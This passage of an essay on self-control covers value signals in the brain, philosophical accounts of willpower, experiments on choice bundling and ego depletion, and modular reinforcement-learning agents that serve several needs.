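The one-system view is based on the common-currency hypothesis that the brain values every option on a single scale so that it can compare unlike things, such as a meal and a sum of money. Kable and Glimcher call the valuation areas a "final common pathway" to choice. Hare and colleagues point out that the part of the vmPFC that tracked their dieters' wants largely overlaps with areas that four earlier studies linked to value.

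In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not use such a scale by default. An animal can learn which action to take by strengthening whatever has worked, without storing a value for each option, and people can choose by rules of thumb, such as buying the brand they know. An economist could still calculate values from these choices, and brain activity could rise and fall with those values because people pay more attention to things they prefer. If Hayden and Niv are right, it is a mistake to look for one valuation system or two, since there may be none. Their argument is strongest against studies that only find a correlation with preference. Glimcher and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because activity matched each person's discount curve across many delays, though attention might follow that curve too.

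Another challenge is to explain where values come from. Juechems and Summerfield observe in *Where does value come from?* that an animal has to work out how much an apple is worth from its taste and the state of its own body, because nobody gives it a score for each action as a video game does. They suggest that the brain keeps a target for each need and values whatever brings the animal closer to its targets. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the target is √(3² + 4²), or 5. A unit of water reduces this to 4.24 and a unit of food to 4.47, so it drinks. They think people may have similar targets for money, health and moral worth.

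In this theory, the animal has several needs but still compares its options on one scale, by how much each reduces the distance. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed formula of this kind turns many drives into one quantity, but argue that it does not work for a need that acts as a limit. Suppose an animal can collect 10 units of food in the open at a 4 per cent risk of death, or hide and collect nothing, and must keep its average risk no higher than 2 per cent. Its best policy is to go out with a probability of one half. An agent that maximises the average of a single reward never needs to randomise, because one of the two options is always at least as good as a mixture of them.

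### Neurons with different horizons

Scans average the activity of very large numbers of cells, so a single curve in a scan could be the average of many different ones. Recordings from individual dopamine neurons show such variety. Hamidi and Deacon cite 2024 work in which different dopamine neurons signalled errors in predicting different features of the situation, and 2025 work that found several independent pathways carrying signals about the state of the body to the dopamine system.

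The most relevant differences between dopamine neurons are in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained mice to associate four smells with water arriving after different delays, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed, some responded strongly only to the smell that signalled the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Exponential curves generally fit individual neurons' responses better than hyperbolic ones. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues think it was biased because it used unannounced rewards to represent zero delay, and dopamine neurons respond especially strongly to surprises.

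Averaging exponential discounters with different rates produces a curve that looks hyperbolic. Suppose three learners keep 90, 60 and 30 per cent of a reward's value for each second of delay. The table compares their average with a hyperbola whose discount parameter, k, is two-thirds per second, and with the middle learner alone.

| Delay in seconds | Average of the three | Hyperbola | Middle learner alone |
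|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The average falls quickly at first because the two impatient learners soon lose interest. At long delays, nearly all the remaining value comes from the patient one, so the average falls slowly. (Sozou's animal gets the same curve by averaging over possible risks instead of over learners.)

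The pooled group also reverses its preferences, although none of its members does. If the choice is between 5 now and 10 in two seconds, the average values are 5 and 4.2, so the group takes the 5. Eight seconds earlier, the averages were 0.75 and 1.18, so the group preferred to wait for the 10. At both times, the two impatient learners value the 5 more and the patient one values the 10 more. But eight seconds earlier, the impatient learners put almost no value on either reward, so the patient one's preference determined the group's.

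Adding values with constant weights turns drives for food and sleep into a single maximizer, but not learners with different horizons. Each learner always discounts from the present, so the relative weight of later rewards in the total changes as time passes. The three learners therefore form a coalition without bargaining or taking turns. On this model Ainslie's curve would result from having many parts, whereas in his own theory a single valuing mechanism has the curve and the successive selves result from it.

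Masset and colleagues have not shown that mice choose this way. They used how eagerly the mice licked before the water came to estimate how steeply the mice discounted, and this estimate did not correlate with the discounting measured in single neurons. In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and got a reward after 7.35 seconds. The researchers could explain the neurons' activity equally well by assuming that each neuron contributed to its own estimate of value or that all of them shared one. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, discount rates in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's discount rate is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether the neurons belong to one system of valuation or several.

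### Many signals and one readout

Neurons with different horizons would also be useful to an animal with only one set of interests. A learner that keeps 90 per cent of a reward's value for each second of delay would register 8.1 for either a reward of 8.1 now or a reward of 10 in two seconds. A second learner that keeps 30 per cent would register 8.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so comparing the two learners' values reveals both the size and the delay of the reward. Masset and colleagues used this principle to estimate from the neurons' responses when the mice expected water, and the estimates were close to the true delays. If the brain can do the same, a single planner could use the estimated delays to apply whatever discount curve suited the situation, including an exponential one.

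Whether such signals divide a person therefore depends on the readout, the stage that turns them into an action. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes separate circuits in the hypothalamus for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and likens the striatum to a "parliament" that arbitrates between them. Separate circuits are good evidence for separate drives, but a parliament could still act as a single maximizer if each member's number of votes and preferences stayed the same over time. The comparison suggests a coalition only if the votes shift with something other than the person's needs and circumstances, or if the members discount future rewards differently and the striatum simply adds up what they want now.

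For deliberate choices about money and food, the evidence favours one value signal over two competing ones. It is weaker on whether a given consideration always has the same weight in that signal. The dieters in Hare's study sometimes resisted tasty, unhealthy food and sometimes gave in. This may mean that health counted for more on some trials than on others, but the foods also differed between trials. A stricter test would offer each dieter the same food after different cues, when she was equally hungry. If activity in her vmPFC reflected the food's healthiness after one cue but not after another, while her ratings of the food stayed the same, she would be a coalition of selves with a single valuation system.

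## What people do when they resist temptation

The dieters in Hare's brain-scanning study sometimes refused food they found tasty, but the scans can't show how. Ainslie's theory implies that a dieter treats her choice as a precedent for later ones. In a two-system theory, she inhibits an urge. In a one-self theory, she bears the strain of refusing or comes to see the food differently. Some philosophers doubt that she could do any of these things intentionally while she most wants to eat.

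### Resisting what one most wants

Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, illustrates the puzzle with a dieter, Sally, who most wants a slice of key lime pie when the dessert cart reaches her table. According to Davidson's first principle, a person who believes she is free does what she most wants, if she acts intentionally at all. So if Sally most wants the pie, she will eat it without trying to stop herself, and if she wants more to keep to her diet, she will keep to it without needing willpower. *The Willpower Paradox* raises the same problem for psychologists, who commonly define self-control as overriding a desire that is stronger for the moment. Precommitment avoids the puzzle, because someone who moves her alarm at eleven at night doesn't yet want to stay in bed.

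In 1996 the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argued that people can control themselves when tempted without doing so intentionally. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies. Both care more about health than about pleasure, but the smell of the cookies makes the pleasure more vivid. If they happen to think of the cookies as lumps of fat that will curdle in their stomachs, the thought makes them want to stop. They need no motive for having this thought, because it comes from temperament or earlier training. Kennett and Smith conclude that all self-control at the moment of temptation works this way.

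Sripada objects that people resisting an urge give themselves orders and feel that they are straining, which is unlike having a lucky thought. People can also usually tell the difference between doing something, such as adding two large numbers, and daydreaming. A feeling of effort is weak evidence about what changes a desire, but Kennett and Smith still need to explain the feeling.

Alfred Mele allows for more deliberate control. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television though he thinks he ought to be painting the shed. He orders himself to get up, then turns off the set and goes outside. Ian can give the order while he watches, so his desire to give it only has to be stronger than his desire not to give it. One objection is that anyone who wants to keep watching should also want to avoid giving such an order. Mele replies that Ian may be picturing his wife's surprise at the painted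 shed and hardly thinking about what he will miss if he obeys the order. Mele (1998) defends this account and argues that Kennett and Smith's own solution is problematic.

### Whether the mind has to be divided

In Mele's account, a person can exert self-control only while she is doing, or starting to do, what she most wants. Sripada thinks people can exert it in other cases too. In his example, Mike, who was bitten by a dog as a child, is sitting on his boss's sofa when a Labrador starts pawing at his legs. He wants most of all to run, but he judges that running would damage his relationship with his boss. He makes himself stay for several minutes, wanting to flee the whole time, and never begins to get up. Mele would have to say that Mike at least starts to flee, and then weakens the desire by giving himself an order.

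Sripada explains the case by dividing motivation into two systems. The deliberative system weighs reasons and judges what is best. The emotional system, which includes hunger and cravings, responds automatically to events, and its desires can persist whatever the person judges. Only the deliberative system can exert willpower, and only its desires count for or against doing so.

Suppose that Mike's fear has a strength of 10, his wish to keep his boss's good opinion a strength of 6 and his dislike of effort a strength of 2. If all three competed directly, he would run. In Sripada's account, the decision to use willpower depends only on the last two desires, so Mike tries to stay. The attempt can still fail if his fear is too strong. Fear can also discourage him from trying if he expects a long and unsuccessful struggle, but his motive for giving up is then to avoid that struggle. In The Brains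 Blog roundtable, Sripada argues that only a robust faculty of will can explain weakness of will.

The argument works only if Mike's strongest desire is to flee. If his strongest desire is by definition the one he acts on, then it was to stay. If his strongest desire is the one that feels most urgent, people may not always act on their strongest desire, and even an undivided mind could act on a less urgent one. Sripada needs a measure of a desire's strength that doesn't rely on feelings or on what Mike eventually does. One possible measure is what Mike would do if he had to remember a seven-digit number while the dog was there.

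In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't divide the mind. People often try out a choice several times in their heads before acting, and the values they give the options vary from one trial to the next. When the options are close in value, resisting will sometimes seem better, and the person can then renew her effort to ignore the temptation. This would make it look as if a weaker desire were holding back a stronger one. Ainslie's explanation could account for Mike's behaviour if his fear came and went, but not if his desire to flee was far stronger throughout.

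Haas also believes that the mind has several systems, but in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) she denies that people can overcome their strongest desire at the moment they have it. Having several systems is therefore not enough for what Sripada describes. One system must also be able to block another without the blocked system's desires counting in the decision. In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada later broke self-control down into many small mental acts that regulate brief responses, such as the pull of an object on someone's attention. Mike would then be dealing with a succession of urges instead of holding down one large desire for several minutes, and an undivided mind might also be able to deal with urges this way.

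A further objection is that an act produced by one part of the mind may not belong to the whole person. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard offers a possible answer based on Plato's comparison between a soul and a city. A city can act even when its citizens disagree, provided it follows its constitution. Similarly, staying on the sofa can be Mike's own act, even if his fear still motivates him to do otherwise, as long as his way of settling conflicts gives deliberation the authority to decide. For Korsgaard, being governed in this way unifies a person. But if an act has to follow the constitution to be fully a person's own, eating the pie against her judgement is less fully Sally's act, even though people would hold her responsible for it.

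### The person as a team

Another approach treats a person as a team of successive selves. It uses the theory of team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed for cooperation between people. Each member of a team asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" and then does her part in the best joint plan. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold applies this to a series of short-lived selves who each make one choice. In ordinary decision theory, earlier selves can influence later ones, but the tempted self has no rational way to exert willpower. *Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* suggests that the tempted self can ask both what she should do now and what she should do as a person who exists over time.

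The woman with the thesis, for example, faced three weekly choices between 40 now and 100 two days later. If the team adds up the rewards, waiting every time brings 300 and never waiting brings 120, so each self should wait, even if she knows that a lapse today won't affect her later choices. Ainslie's theory predicts that she would take the 40 in that case, because no future cooperation is at stake. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by removing her doubt about her later choices while leaving the temptation in place.

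Team reasoning alone doesn't explain why someone who wants the 40 would adopt the team's point of view. If she can choose her point of view, temptation may lead her to prefer the one that permits a lapse. *Guard against temptation* gives intentions a role in solving such problems. An earlier intention might help by keeping her attention on what is best over time, but the theory must then explain why she doesn't abandon the intention.

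### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie predicts that people and animals will be more patient when they choose a whole series of rewards at once. Ainslie and Monterosso tested this with eight rats in *Building blocks of self-control* (2003). One lever delivered sugar solution immediately, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced the chosen reward once, and in the other half it did so three times, at six-second intervals, before the rat could choose again.

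The rats chose the delayed reward more often when one press produced three rewards. The difference was significant in both halves of the experiment and clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres. Ainslie's formula predicts this effect. With k at 1 per second, one delayed reward would be worth as much as 37.5 microlitres immediately, while three delayed rewards would be worth as much as three immediate rewards of about 51 microlitres each. The rats didn't have to consider whether one choice predicted later ones, because a single press determined all three rewards.

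In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello gave students a series of similar choices about either money or food. One group could choose freely each time. A second group could too, but the experimenters suggested to them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, reports that the suggestion made people more patient and that requiring a single choice had a larger effect. The suggestion had a significant effect for food but not for money.

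Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, compared 30 smokers with 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The students made four choices about money, two weeks apart, and received the amounts they chose. Smokers took the larger, later reward more often when the experimenters suggested or required that they treat the choices as a series, and this preference grew with experience. Non-smokers did not change in this way. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less because they already tended to think about the series. However, the result is preliminary because the 30 smokers were divided among three groups.

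The suggestion comes closest to testing Ainslie's idea of self-prediction, because people remained free to choose differently later. But *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) argues that neither experiment clearly showed bundling. Kirby and Guastello told some students the hypothesis being tested, so those students may have chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. Kirby and Guastello also never collected the later choices they had promised. Hofmeyr and colleagues adjusted each offer based on the person's earlier answers, which gave participants an incentive to misreport their preferences.

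Ainslie and Harrison's team therefore ran another experiment, with 230 students. Participants chose between an amount from $10 to $300 and a larger amount four weeks later. Some made single choices, while others saw two or three choices together, whose starting dates were five weeks apart. Some of those who saw a series had to choose the same option throughout. In the statistical model, constant-rate discounting accounted for about 30 per cent of the single choices. The estimated share was 44 percentage points higher with bundling, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 to 82 points.

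This supports bundling but not Ainslie's explanation of why people bundle voluntarily. Students who could mix their answers still made all their choices on one day, so they could take the small amount today and commit themselves to the larger amount later. A hyperbolic discounter would often prefer that combination. If students gave it up, it was not because a lapse would have made them doubt their later choices. They may have liked giving consistent answers.

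Another problem with many bundling experiments is that a series also offers more money, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this by holding the totals constant. They asked 252 adults to choose between an imaginary $500 starting immediately and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. The average delay people would accept before the first instalment of the $1,000 rose from 266 days for one instalment to 443 for three and 715 for nine, a moderate effect (partial eta squared = 0.10). For someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment, the hyperbolic discounting formula predicts about 410 days for three instalments and 650 for nine. The averages are close to these predictions, though individuals varied widely.

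*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) reports a similar experiment with 302 smokers. Bundling made them give more weight to delayed gains, and had a larger effect on delayed losses. Treatment might therefore work better if it emphasised the repeated harms of smoking rather than the repeated benefits of quitting, but the experiment used imaginary money and did not measure smoking.

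An experiment on self-prediction would have to leave later choices open and change only how strongly people thought today's choice predicted them. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, acknowledges that the feedback involved in self-prediction is notoriously hard to study. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which alcoholics drank punch with or without alcohol. Believing that the punch contained alcohol increased their craving, but the alcohol itself did not. The belief may have made them lose confidence in their ability to abstain, or the thought of alcohol may have triggered a craving in some other way.

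Thinking about a series of choices can also weaken restraint. Some consumer researchers have found that people are more likely to indulge now if they see similar choices ahead, because they expect to choose better next time. O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person would reason this way. Ainslie's explanation requires people to see today's choice as evidence about later ones, so just reminding them that later choices exist may not help.

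### Resolve and suppression

Ainslie long used "willpower" to mean keeping personal rules, which he now calls resolve. His 2021 article distinguishes this from suppression, which is keeping one's attention off a temptation or not letting oneself reconsider its value. He compares them to two ways a legislator can protect an unpopular proposal. Resolve is like attaching the proposal to a larger, more popular bill, and suppression is like holding the floor and avoiding recognising opponents. A smoker using resolve treats tonight's refusal as part of quitting for good, while a smoker using suppression tries not to think about the cigarette.

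Suppression is useful for brief acts. Someone jumping over a puddle needs to ignore an itch and avoid reconsidering the jump halfway through. But suppression is hard to sustain, because whenever a person asks whether it is still worth the effort, she has to consider the alternative again. Resolve can survive this, because a person who has resolved not to smoke can consider a cigarette directly and still think that smoking it would put too much at risk. If she reliably keeps her rule against smoking, resisting may become effortless and feel like a habit.

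Ainslie also distinguishes the effort of resisting from the pleasure a person gives up. He thinks the restraint cost in Fudenberg and Levine's model describes the size of the temptation, not the effort of resisting it by a particular method. He doubts Kurzban and colleagues' proposal that the feeling of effort simply measures missed opportunities, because wasting time often feels easy. He suggests that free-ranging thought is itself rewarding and that watching for temptations interrupts it.

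Resolve and suppression can be hard to tell apart in practice. A smoker who looks for exceptions to her rule will often find one, so keeping the rule may require her to stop looking. Ainslie describes Holton's account of resolution as a sophisticated form of suppression. Researchers could try to separate the two by studying people with amnesia who have great difficulty imagining their future. If resolve depends on imagining later choices, these people should be worse at resolve than at suppression.

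In a commentary on the article, Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly emphasised that other people can help sustain someone's resolve by reminding her of her commitments and holding her to them. Her confidence in her later self therefore need not come only from watching her own choices. Ainslie can treat other people's approval as one of the things she would lose by giving in. But if their influence works even when she doesn't see her choice as a precedent, self-prediction explains less of her restraint.

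### Whether restraint runs out

For many years, psychologists explained failures of suppression with ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses a limited resource. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes and leave freshly baked chocolate cookies alone. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had been allowed to eat the sweets lasted about 19. The researchers concluded that resisting the food had used up some of the students' willpower.

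Ainslie points to a later result that is hard to explain by literal exhaustion. In 2006 Mark Muraven found that people showed less self-control when they merely expected a demanding task. They had not yet used the supposed resource, so they may have been saving effort or may have become less willing to exert it.

Large replications have since cast doubt on the effect itself. A 2010 review of published experiments had estimated it at 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,100 participants and found an effect of only 0.04, which was not statistically significant. A 2021 project led by Kathleen Vohs, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, found an effect of 0.06 in its main analysis. Its data were about four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. Another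 project, led by Junhua Dang with 12 laboratories, found a significant effect of only 0.10.

In 2024 Baumeister and colleagues defended the resource model, arguing that brief laboratory tasks may be too weak and that people conserve their willpower before it runs out. Longer tasks may well tire people, but this revised model is hard to distinguish from Ainslie's view that suppression stops being worth the effort. *Attentional and Motivational Mechanisms of Self-Control* also rejects the resource model and explains self-control by shifts in attention and priorities.

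The replications weaken one argument for a separate store of willpower, but they don't show that people never inhibit urges. Sripada's deliberative system could block a desire without using up anything it needed for the next task. The replications also don't refute the dessert experiment, in which people had to remember a number while choosing. That experiment tested competition for attention during the choice, whereas ego depletion predicts weaker self-control after an earlier task has ended.

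### Avoiding temptation

People who report good self-control don't seem to spend much time resisting temptation in everyday life. In a 2012 study, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues gave 205 adults beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and goals, and tried to resist less often.

Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed 159 students in a 2017 study. Students who reported more temptations over one week had made less progress towards their goals by the end of term, but how much they resisted did not predict their progress. Inzlicht and Malte Friese therefore called willpower overrated in their commentary on Ainslie's article. They think people reach long-term goals mainly by other means.

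These studies leave open whether people with good self-control deliberately avoid temptation. They may instead have weaker desires, or they may follow rules so reliably that they no longer recognize certain options as temptations. Ainslie could count such rule-following as successful resolve. Experimenters can't determine which explanation is right by asking people about temptations they noticed.

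Experiments that assign people a strategy provide better evidence. In 2016 Angela Duckworth and colleagues asked some students to change their surroundings to make studying easier, such as by removing distractions, and asked others to resist temptations directly. The students who changed their surroundings were better at meeting their study goals, partly because they felt less tempted. This supports advice such as putting a phone in another room.

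*Will-powered* (2022) questions whether avoiding temptation is a form of self-control independent of willpower, since carrying out a plan to avoid temptation often takes willpower. A student who decides to leave her phone in the kitchen may have to stop looking at it and take it there. Planning ahead lets her face the temptation when it is weaker, but she may still have to resist what she most wants at that moment.

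## Whether one learner or several best serves many needs

Inner conflict could be a by-product of good design, if a divided decision-maker serves an animal's many needs better than an undivided one. That would explain why natural selection has not removed it, even though it seems like a defect: a person whose motives never conflicted would need neither willpower nor ways of avoiding temptation.

### Conflict in a system with one purpose

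In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) mathematically analyzed decision-making structures. They assumed that a structure serves a single purpose but that the animal's physiology limits what the structure can compute. They found that the best possible structure under such limits can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Natural selection can therefore produce inner conflict even if it acts only on the whole animal.

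A simple example shows how limited computation can have this effect. Suppose an animal must decide whether to leave its burrow. The food outside is worth 2, 6 or 10, the danger subtracts 0, 4 or 8 from that, and all nine combinations are equally common. The table shows the animal's net gain from going out.

| | Danger costs 0 | Danger costs 4 | Danger costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food worth 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
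| Food worth 6 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Food worth 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

An animal that could compare the two amounts would go out whenever the food's benefit exceeded the danger's harm, and would gain 28 over the nine combinations. But suppose it has one detector for food and one for danger, and each can signal only yes or no. If each detector is set to maximize the whole animal's gain using only its own information, the food detector signals yes when the food's benefit exceeds the average harm from danger (4), and the danger detector signals yes when the harm is less than the average benefit of food (6). The animal can then gain at most 24, however it combines the two signals.

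The animal can gain 26 if the danger detector sends a yes only when there is no danger at all, and the animal goes out whenever it gets at least one yes. No pair of yes-or-no signals does better. The stricter detector is biased because it acts as if danger mattered more to the animal than it does, and it disagrees with the food detector in five of the nine combinations instead of four. The animal still does better with this detector than with two unbiased ones.

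This animal still goes out for food worth 6 when the danger is worth −8, and it makes the same mistake every time. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, show that even the best possible network makes systematic mistakes for almost all tasks and a wide range of limits on its complexity.

However, the animal's choices fit a fixed utility function in which the three levels of danger reduce utility by 0, 3 and 5, so it isn't a coalition. Someone who watched it without knowing about the detectors would think it was rather bold and had consistent preferences.

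Parts can also compete because they have different information. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organisation whose coordinator divides limited resources among systems with different tasks. Each system has private information about how much it needs, so the systems compete and the coordinator has to arbitrate between their demands.

These models show that a well-designed brain can contain conflict, but not that any particular human conflict comes from good design. An addict's craving, for example, may still be a defect.

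### Four needs in a grid world

Division might also help an animal learn how to meet its needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared an undivided artificial learner with a divided one. Each part of the divided learner served a different need, unlike the habitual and goal-directed controllers of animal psychology, which differ in how they choose.

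Both learners moved around a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. A learner had four internal levels, like the body's levels of sugar and water, each with a set-point of 5. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and rose when the learner moved to a square containing the matching resource. A learner that stayed beside one resource would run short of the other three. Each learner could detect its own levels and the resources on the nine squares around it, and had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

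The undivided learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. The researchers rewarded it for reducing its overall distance from the four set-points. The divided learner had four smaller networks, each rewarded for bringing one level closer to its set-point. It added the four networks' estimates for each action and usually took the action with the highest total. Both learners had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

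Reinforcement learners usually have to make some random moves, or they may keep repeating the first tolerable behaviour they find. Both learners began by moving at random, and the researchers varied the number of steps it took for the share of random moves to fall to 1 per cent, from one to 10,000. The undivided learner did better with more random moves, while the divided learner did about equally well however few it made. With almost no random moves, the divided learner matched or beat the best undivided learners.

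Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the divided learner explores without being explicitly programmed to, because one network's pursuit of a known reward serves as exploration for the others. For example, a hungry animal that goes to a distant field for food also finds out whether there is water there.

The divided learner also brought its levels to the set-points sooner, while the undivided one overshot at first. At step 15,000, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither learner had encountered. The divided learner kept its other three levels steady, but the change badly disturbed the undivided learner's other levels, which did not clearly recover.

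The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to various environments, including some that change over time. Divided learners again explored without prompting and coped better with change, and they still maintained their levels well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes their ability to cope with change and with more needs to this exploration and to a more efficient representation of the world. It suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

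The gain in efficiency is easiest to see in a learner that stores its values in a table. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner faces 25 × 25 × 25, or 15,625, situations. If the task is split between one learner that ignores the wolf and another that ignores the food, each faces only 625. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* raises the same difficulty for models of human behaviour, since natural surroundings contain many relevant objects. But in Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 experiment, all four small networks received the same information as the large one, so any such saving had to come from what each network learned to ignore.

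These are early results from simple simulated worlds. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes ensembles of learners as a promising way to adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. The learners in an ensemble can learn from different samples while all pursuing the same reward. Some of the benefit of dividing a learner may therefore come from having several estimates, even if the parts have no separate needs.

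### A problem with the comparison

The reward formulas may also explain part of the difference. Dulberg and colleagues measured the undivided learner's overall distance from its set-points as

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is one level's distance from its set-point. The learner's reward at each step was the fall in D. For a network that looks after a single level, the same formula reduces to d².

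Suppose three of the levels are 1 unit below their set-points and the fourth is exactly right. Bringing one of the three up to its set-point lowers D from √3 to √2, which earns the undivided learner a reward of 0.32. If the fourth level is instead fixed at 20, 15 units from its set-point, the same improvement lowers D from √50,628 to √50,627 and earns only 0.002. In the divided learner, the network responsible for the improved level earns 1 in both cases.

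Fixing one level therefore removed almost all of the undivided learner's reward for looking after the others. That learner's collapse may show only that this formula combines needs poorly. A fairer comparison would use an undivided learner rewarded for reducing the sum of the four squared distances, since it too would earn 1 for the improvement before and after the change. The formula seems less likely to explain the difference in exploration, because all four levels started equally far from their set-points.

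### Parts that assume they will get their way

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each part of an agent learns from its own reward and sends an arbiter a value for every possible action. The arbiter chooses the action with the highest total. If each part recommended only one action, the arbiter could miss the best action overall. Suppose one part values three actions at 1, 0 and 0.8, and another values them at 0, 1 and 0.8. Neither would recommend the third action, but it has the highest total, 1.6.

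Whether the totals are accurate depends on how the parts learn. In Sarsa, a part learns the value of an action from what the whole agent actually does next. In Q-learning, the part calculates that value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for the part's own reward. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent learns to get as much total reward as possible if the parts use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

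For example, an agent with two parts might have to choose between an action that gives each part a reward of 0.6 and a fork where one path gives 1 to the first part and the other gives 1 to the second. Q-learning calculates the fork's value for each part as if the agent will then take the path that is best for that part, so the value is 1 for each. These values add up to 2, so the agent goes to the fork. But it can take only one path, so it gets a total reward of 1 instead of 1.2.

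With Sarsa, the parts learn the fork's value from the paths the agent actually takes. If the agent always takes the first path, one part values the fork at 1 and the other at 0. If it takes each path half the time, both value the fork at 0.5. The total is 1 either way, so the agent chooses the option worth 1.2 instead.

The Q-learning agent is also inconsistent. Given a direct choice between 0.6 for each part and 1 for only one part, it would take 0.6 for each. It prefers 1 for one part only when it has to go through the fork to get it. No fixed utility function over these outcomes fits both choices, so the agent is a coalition, even though its arbiter adds values with constant weights. Adding values produces a maximizer only if each part's values reflect what the whole agent will do.

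People may make a similar mistake. The woman with the thesis might turn down a plan to write on Saturday morning and then have dinner with friends, because she would rather keep the day free. The free day seems valuable both as a whole day for writing and as a whole day with friends, but she can use it for only one.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show that this way of learning can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose an agent can reach one of two goals, each worth 1 to a different part, and reaching either ends the task. Each part calculates the value of waiting a step as if the agent will reach that part's goal next. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward keeps 90 per cent of its value for each step of delay, each part values waiting at 0.9. Waiting therefore has a total value of 1.8, while reaching a goal has a total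 value of only 1, so the agent waits forever.

Laroche and colleagues compare this agent to Buridan's ass, which in the old paradox is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Whether the agent gets stuck, however, depends on how much its parts value future rewards, not on a tie between options, and choosing at random now and then would not fix the problem. With two equal goals, the agent gets stuck only when the discount factor is above 0.5.

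Dulberg and colleagues' networks use Q-learning, so they can make the same error. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.5 because that suited the undivided learner best, and this may be one reason the networks did well anyway. If the payments at the fork come one step later than the 0.6 for each part, each part values the fork at only 0.5. These values add up to 1, so the agent correctly takes the option worth 1.2. But a discount factor of 0.5 doesn't make the networks safe in general. For an agent with four moves, all reversible, Laroche and colleagues' guarantee against getting stuck requires a discount factor of at most one-third and no negative rewards.

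The grid world is also more forgiving than the fork, because a learner can meet one need now and another later. As a neglected level falls, the network responsible for it can gain more reward, and its values can eventually outweigh those of the other networks. Russell and Zimdars's result is about an agent's behaviour after it has learned, but in a life of 30,000 steps, a learner that quickly finds a fairly good way of behaving can do better than one that would eventually find the best.

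Laroche and colleagues tested the alternatives in a maze, where an agent earned 1 point for each piece of fruit and lost 10 when one of two ghosts touched it. The maze has about 10²⁸ possible states, too many to learn one by one. When each part of the agent planned as if it alone controlled the agent's actions, the agent got stuck if the discount factor was high. It scored well with a low discount factor, but its performance became unstable when the researchers added noise.

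Parts that assumed the agent would move at random never got stuck, but they overestimated the danger near the ghosts and left fruit there. Agents made of the third kind of part, which predicted what the whole agent would do, scored well and coped with noise. Predicting the whole agent's behavior is the principle behind Sarsa, and it doesn't require the parts to bargain or agree.

### Needs on different scales

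Adding values also requires a common scale. Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 experiment provided one by giving all four needs the same set-point, starting level and rate of decline. Simpkins and Isbell first tested their rabbit with similar rewards for finding food and avoiding the wolf. When they multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, a rabbit that added the parts' values settled at a lower score. Its fear of the wolf outweighed its hunger when it should have looked for food.

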